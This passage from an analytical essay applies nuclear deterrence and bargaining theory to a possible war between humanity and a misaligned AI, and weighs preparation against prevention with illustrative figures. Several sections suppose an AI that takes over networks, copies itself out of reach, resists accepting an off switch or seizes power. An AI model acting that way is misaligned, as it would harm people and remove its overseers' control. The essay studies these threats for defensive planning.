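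The economists' doubts about organisation are the part of the nuclear literature that applies most directly to AI. Unlike their damage estimates, these doubts don't depend on blast and fire, which a computer attack doesn't cause. A country under AI attack could find its factories largely idle, as Germany's were after 1945, even with almost no physical damage. But most of its engineers would still be alive, which would give it one advantage over the survivors Kahn imagined.

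### How abruptly the bomb changed the balance of power

Whether society gets a chance to recover depends on how quickly a technological lead becomes decisive. Christiano, who wrote the early account of slow failure, called nuclear weapons the leading example of rapid change once a technology crosses a threshold. He tried to measure that change in a forum post, *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*.

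The bomb's advantage grew more gradually than its reputation suggests. During the Second World War, and probably for several years afterwards, a nuclear weapon cost about as much as ordinary explosives of the same power. Even with the full cost of the Manhattan Project included, killing people with the wartime bombs cost roughly as much as killing them by firebombing. By 1950, when the United States had more than 100 bombs, they were about ten times cheaper. Christiano estimated that the bomb took four years to develop and another four to overtake ordinary explosives by a wide margin, at a time when the economy took about 20 years to double. His best guess, which he invited readers to correct, was that a four-year lead would give a decisive strategic advantage and a two-year lead would not.

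The United States had almost exactly the lead he described, from its first nuclear test in July 1945 to the first Soviet test in August 1949, but it did not come to dominate the world. One reader pointed out that it had fewer than 100 bombs even in 1948, and that new jet fighters might have shot down its slow bombers. The Harmon committee's report supports this objection, since American officers in 1949 did not think their bombs alone would make the Soviet Union surrender.

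Others replied that the United States had an advantage and chose not to use it. A country that meant to use its monopoly, they argued, would have built more bombs and maintained them better. The history can't settle this, because nobody tried to use the monopoly. It shows that a state may leave a lead unused for moral and political reasons, but we have no particular reason to expect the same restraint from a misaligned AI.

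One reader also questioned cost as a measure and proposed using the time needed to destroy each target instead, because a single aircraft could now do what had once taken a bombing campaign. Brodie had made the same point in 1946. By that measure, the change came with the first bomb, although it took years to build enough bombs for a war.

AI differs most from nuclear weapons in the delay between invention and mass production. Anyone with the necessary computers can copy a finished program almost at once, so a lead in hacking or persuasion could become usable within days. Robots and biological weapons would still have to be made in factories and laboratories, so a lead in those would take longer to use. The American nuclear monopoly is therefore a poor guide to how fast an AI could take over networks, though it is much more useful for judging how fast one could take over territory.

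### What surviving nuclear weapons can prevent

A lead in weapons is worth much less once the other side can hit back. James Fearon, a political scientist who studies the causes of war, expects this to limit what any state could do with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. In his chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he argues that a state with AGI could not reliably protect its cities from nuclear attack. A rival without AGI could still send missiles, smuggle a bomb in or hide one there beforehand.

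Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, went through the details in an interview with 80,000 Hours. They described three ways in which a state could escape retaliation:

- **Destroy every weapon.** The attacker would have to find submarines in tens of millions of square miles of noisy ocean, and missile trucks that hide under bridges and netting, all at the same moment.
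- **Cut the weapons off from their commanders.** Some command bunkers are about 700 metres underground. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister, to be opened if the country has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to launch its missiles automatically.
- **Shoot down whatever the enemy launches.** Decoys are usually much cheaper than interceptors.

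Winter-Levy noted that one submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that missed just one submarine could lose its largest cities. As a made-up example, suppose a country has ten submarines at sea, and AI gives the attacker a 95% chance of sinking each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker has only about a 60% chance of sinking all ten. At 99% each, it still has about a 10% chance of missing at least one. In reality the chances would not be independent, because one breakthrough in detection could expose the whole fleet. But the attacker could not test its method on the real fleet first, so its president would have to trust the estimate.

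*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) puts the reasoning into a formula. Let I be the cost of attacking, D the damage from retaliation and π the chance that the first strike disarms the enemy. An attack pays only if the prize is worth more than

(I + (1 − π)D) / π.

If I is 1, D is 100 and π is 90%, the prize must be worth more than about 12, compared with 1.1 without retaliation. The paper argues that the threat of retaliation would not restrain a race to AGI, because the winner would completely dominate the loser, who could never strike back. If Fearon's argument is correct, we can't assume this.

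Much depends on how fast the technology advances, because defenders have cheap countermeasures, such as decoys, netting and faster trucks, but need time to use them. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that progress has always been slow enough for rivals to protect their forces, but that this could change if AI conducts AI research. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, also thinks a large lead could make a disarming strike possible. Winter-Levy accepts that rapid AI progress could open such gaps. He would worry more about a better way to analyse existing satellite data, which rivals might never notice, than about an ocean full of new sensors, which they would see.

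Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, thinks it is easy to overstate the military benefits of getting AGI first. That seems right for the next few years of a race between states, because an attacker needs to be nearly certain of succeeding at many difficult tasks at once. The claim is less clearly right if research makes decades of progress in months.

Goldstein and Salib (2025) point out in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that even a secure arsenal would not stop a state with AGI from winning wars in third countries, where the stakes are too low for a nuclear threat to be believable. States that feared for their arsenals might also let more officers order a launch, or build automatic systems like Dead Hand. Either step would make an accidental nuclear war more likely.

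### Retaliation against something without cities

Nuclear weapons offer much less protection against a misaligned AI that acts for itself than against a state that uses AI, because they deter an attacker only if it has something to lose and the defender knows where to aim. The AI's data centres may be in the defender's own cities. A submarine commander who lost contact with home might retaliate against a foreign government that had done nothing. RAND's players could not tell at first whether China or a rogue AI had attacked Los Angeles, even though their telephones still worked.

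Rendall and colleagues warn that an escaped superintelligence could itself become the dominant power. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* notes that a misaligned system might disempower both the United States and China. Their nuclear-armed submarines might not prevent this, and a clever system might try to get the two countries to use them on each other.

The formula for a first strike still applies, but D now stands for the AI's loss of electricity, chips and human labour. D shrinks as robots take over human work and as the AI stores copies of itself in more places. An AI about to be replaced by a successor may ignore D altogether. Deterrence is therefore weakest in the cases where an AI's attack would be hardest for humans to survive.

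### Why an AI and humanity might fight

An AI with little fear of retaliation may still prefer a deal to war, since war wastes resources that both sides want. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein uses a standard bargaining model, which Fearon helped develop, to ask when a deal would fail.

In the model, two sides contest resources worth 1. War destroys a fraction d of the resources, and the winner takes the rest. If the AI's chance of winning is p, war is worth p(1 − d) to the AI and (1 − p)(1 − d) to humanity. With even odds and a fifth of the resources destroyed, war is worth 0.4 to each side, so both would do better with any split that gave each more than 0.4. As long as the two sides agree about the odds, there is always a split that both prefer to war, because peace preserves the resources that war would destroy.

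One reason for war is private information, the things each side knows about its own strength that the other does not. If each side believes it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects 0.56 from a war, and no division of 1 can give both of them that much. Goldstein thinks such disagreements are especially likely between people and AI. Scores on multiple-choice tests can't be converted into odds of victory, there is no earlier war to learn from, and human leaders may assume that a machine could never be a serious opponent. Each side also has an incentive to bluff.

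A second reason is a commitment problem, in which both sides would accept a deal but cannot trust each other to keep it. Suppose both sides know that humans have a 60% chance of winning today but will have only a 20% chance next year. Fighting now is worth 0.48 to humans. Next year the AI could expect 0.64 from a war and would settle for no less, leaving humans with at most 0.36. The AI might sincerely promise them half, but nothing would hold it to that promise once it was stronger, so humans do better to attack now. If their chance of winning would fall only to 40%, they could still keep up to 0.52 next year, so waiting would be better. Sudden jumps in the AI's ability are therefore more dangerous than steady growth.

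Some deals are unsafe because they themselves shift the balance of power. An AI that agrees to have an off switch has less power in the next negotiation, and so do humans who let an AI improve itself. Goldstein compares this to the Golan Heights in 1967, where a compromise was hard to keep because whoever held the high ground would gain a military advantage.

Goldstein also expects a war between humans and AI to be hard to limit. States sometimes spare each other's cities because each has cities to lose. Kahn's hope that the leading side would stop bombing in return for good terms relied on this symmetry. An AI may have no cities, civilians or territory for humans to spare. Goldstein's remedies include giving AI systems their own territory and publishing a "price list" that matches each human city to a cluster of computers. The list would give the two sides something to bargain over, provided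 the AI could not copy itself elsewhere.

### How long such a war might last

Goldstein explains why a war might start, and other research on bargaining suggests how long it might last. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) argues that private information explains the early stages of a war better than it explains a long one. Each side learns from battle what the other can do, and after a few years both usually know. A commitment problem can persist however much they learn, because knowing the enemy's strength does not make its promises more reliable.

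Civil wars tend to last longer than wars between states. Powell reports that 78 wars between states from 1816 to 1985 lasted about 15 months on average, and only six lasted five years or more. Of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten. *Civil War Termination* (2013) explains part of the gap. States keep their armies after a peace deal, while rebels usually have to disarm and hope that the government keeps its word, so they often fight for all or nothing instead. An AI that had to accept an off switch would be in the rebels' position, and so would people who had to hand over their power stations.

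Civil wars vary greatly in length, though. According to *Why Do Some Civil Wars Last So Much Longer Than Others?*, those that begin as coups or revolutions tend to be short, while those in which rebels fund themselves with contraband such as opium or diamonds tend to be long. An AI that took over from inside a government or a company would resemble a coup. Scattered copies that paid for their computers through fraud would be more like rebels funded by contraband. The comparison is only suggestive, because rebel armies cannot copy themselves.

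*Long Wars* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2026) qualifies Powell's view. In its model, a strong side can get a large share only by proving its strength, which it does by fighting for long enough. Private information can therefore also make a long war unavoidable. An AI that improved during the war would add to the problem, because what its opponents had learned about its strength might soon be out of date.

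Rapid improvement could also end the war quickly, by making one side too strong to resist. Together, the models suggest that a fast shift in power makes war more likely but probably shorter. A slower shift leaves more room for a deal, but if the two sides fight anyway and neither can safely disarm, the war could last for years.

The value of preparation depends on more than the size of a country's stocks. Leventoğlu and Slantchev show in *The Armed Peace* that when both sides want to settle as soon as possible, neither can credibly threaten a long fight after a surprise attack. An attacker can then expect to lose less by attacking, so deterrence can fail. Food and generators would make it possible for a country to hold out, but an AI might still expect the government to accept generous terms on the second day.

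Goldstein applies his model only to AI with roughly human-level power. A far more powerful system would have as little need to bargain with people as people have to bargain with ants. His analysis covers the takeover attempts that humans have some chance of defeating, and what is worth preparing for depends heavily on what share of all attempts these are.

### What preparation can change

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a misaligned AI will attempt a takeover. Of these attempts, 25% are contestable, and humans lose half of those. The rest are unwinnable. The risk of losing is then 17.5%, of which 15 percentage points come from unwinnable attempts and 2.5 from contestable ones.

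Suppose the same money could buy either of two improvements. Better preparation for a long struggle would cut the share of contestable attempts that humans lose from 50% to 30%. Better prevention would cut the chance of any attempt from 20% to 19%. The table shows the benefit of each, and how the comparison changes if only 5% of attempts are contestable. The figures are illustrative.

| | 25% of attempts are contestable | 5% are contestable |
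|---|---|---|
| Total risk at the start | 17.5% | 19.5% |
| Part of it from contestable attempts | 2.5 points | 0.5 points |
| Saved by preparing for a struggle | 1 point | 0.2 points |
| Saved by preventing attempts | 0.875 points | 0.975 points |

In the first column, preparing for a struggle is slightly better, even though unwinnable attempts account for six-sevenths of the risk. In the second, prevention is almost five times as good as preparing. The two options are equal when about 22% of attempts are contestable, so a planner who uses these figures has to decide whether the true share is higher or lower.

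The example also shows that prevention does well over such a wide range because it reduces both kinds of attempt, while stocks and backup systems help with only one. Preparation has to be much cheaper or much more effective to beat prevention. A measure that cut contestable losses only from 50% to 45% would save a quarter of a point in the first column, less than a third of what prevention saves.

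Some measures, such as the hardening that Gruetzemacher proposes, could turn an unwinnable attempt into a contestable one. If hardening raised the contestable share from 25% to 30%, it would lower the risk of catastrophe by half a percentage point. If society had already prepared well enough to lose only 30% of contestable struggles, the same hardening would lower the risk by 0.7 points. Hardening and endurance each reduce risk more when the other is in place, so assessing them separately undervalues both.

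Preparation may also change how many attempts occur. If it deterred enough AI systems to reduce the chance of an attempt from 20% to 19%, the total saving would rise from 1 percentage point to about 1.8. But if it made developers bolder and raised that chance to a little over 21%, the benefit would disappear. A small effect on behaviour can therefore matter as much as the generators and food stores, and neither the nuclear record nor the AI incidents of 2026 show whether preparation would make attempts more or less likely.

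Counting only wins and losses leaves out the people who die in a struggle that humanity wins. Food and medicine would save many of them without changing who wins, which is a reason to prepare somewhat more than the table implies. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, RAND's Frelinger and Mueller (2026) favour resilience on similar grounds. They want the United States to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, and to keep its later options open.

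The contestable share will probably fall as AI systems grow stronger and need fewer people, unless defences improve at the same rate. If the share is 30% now and will be 10% in five years, radios and printed plans that are ready next spring are a better purchase than a power network that takes ten years to rebuild.
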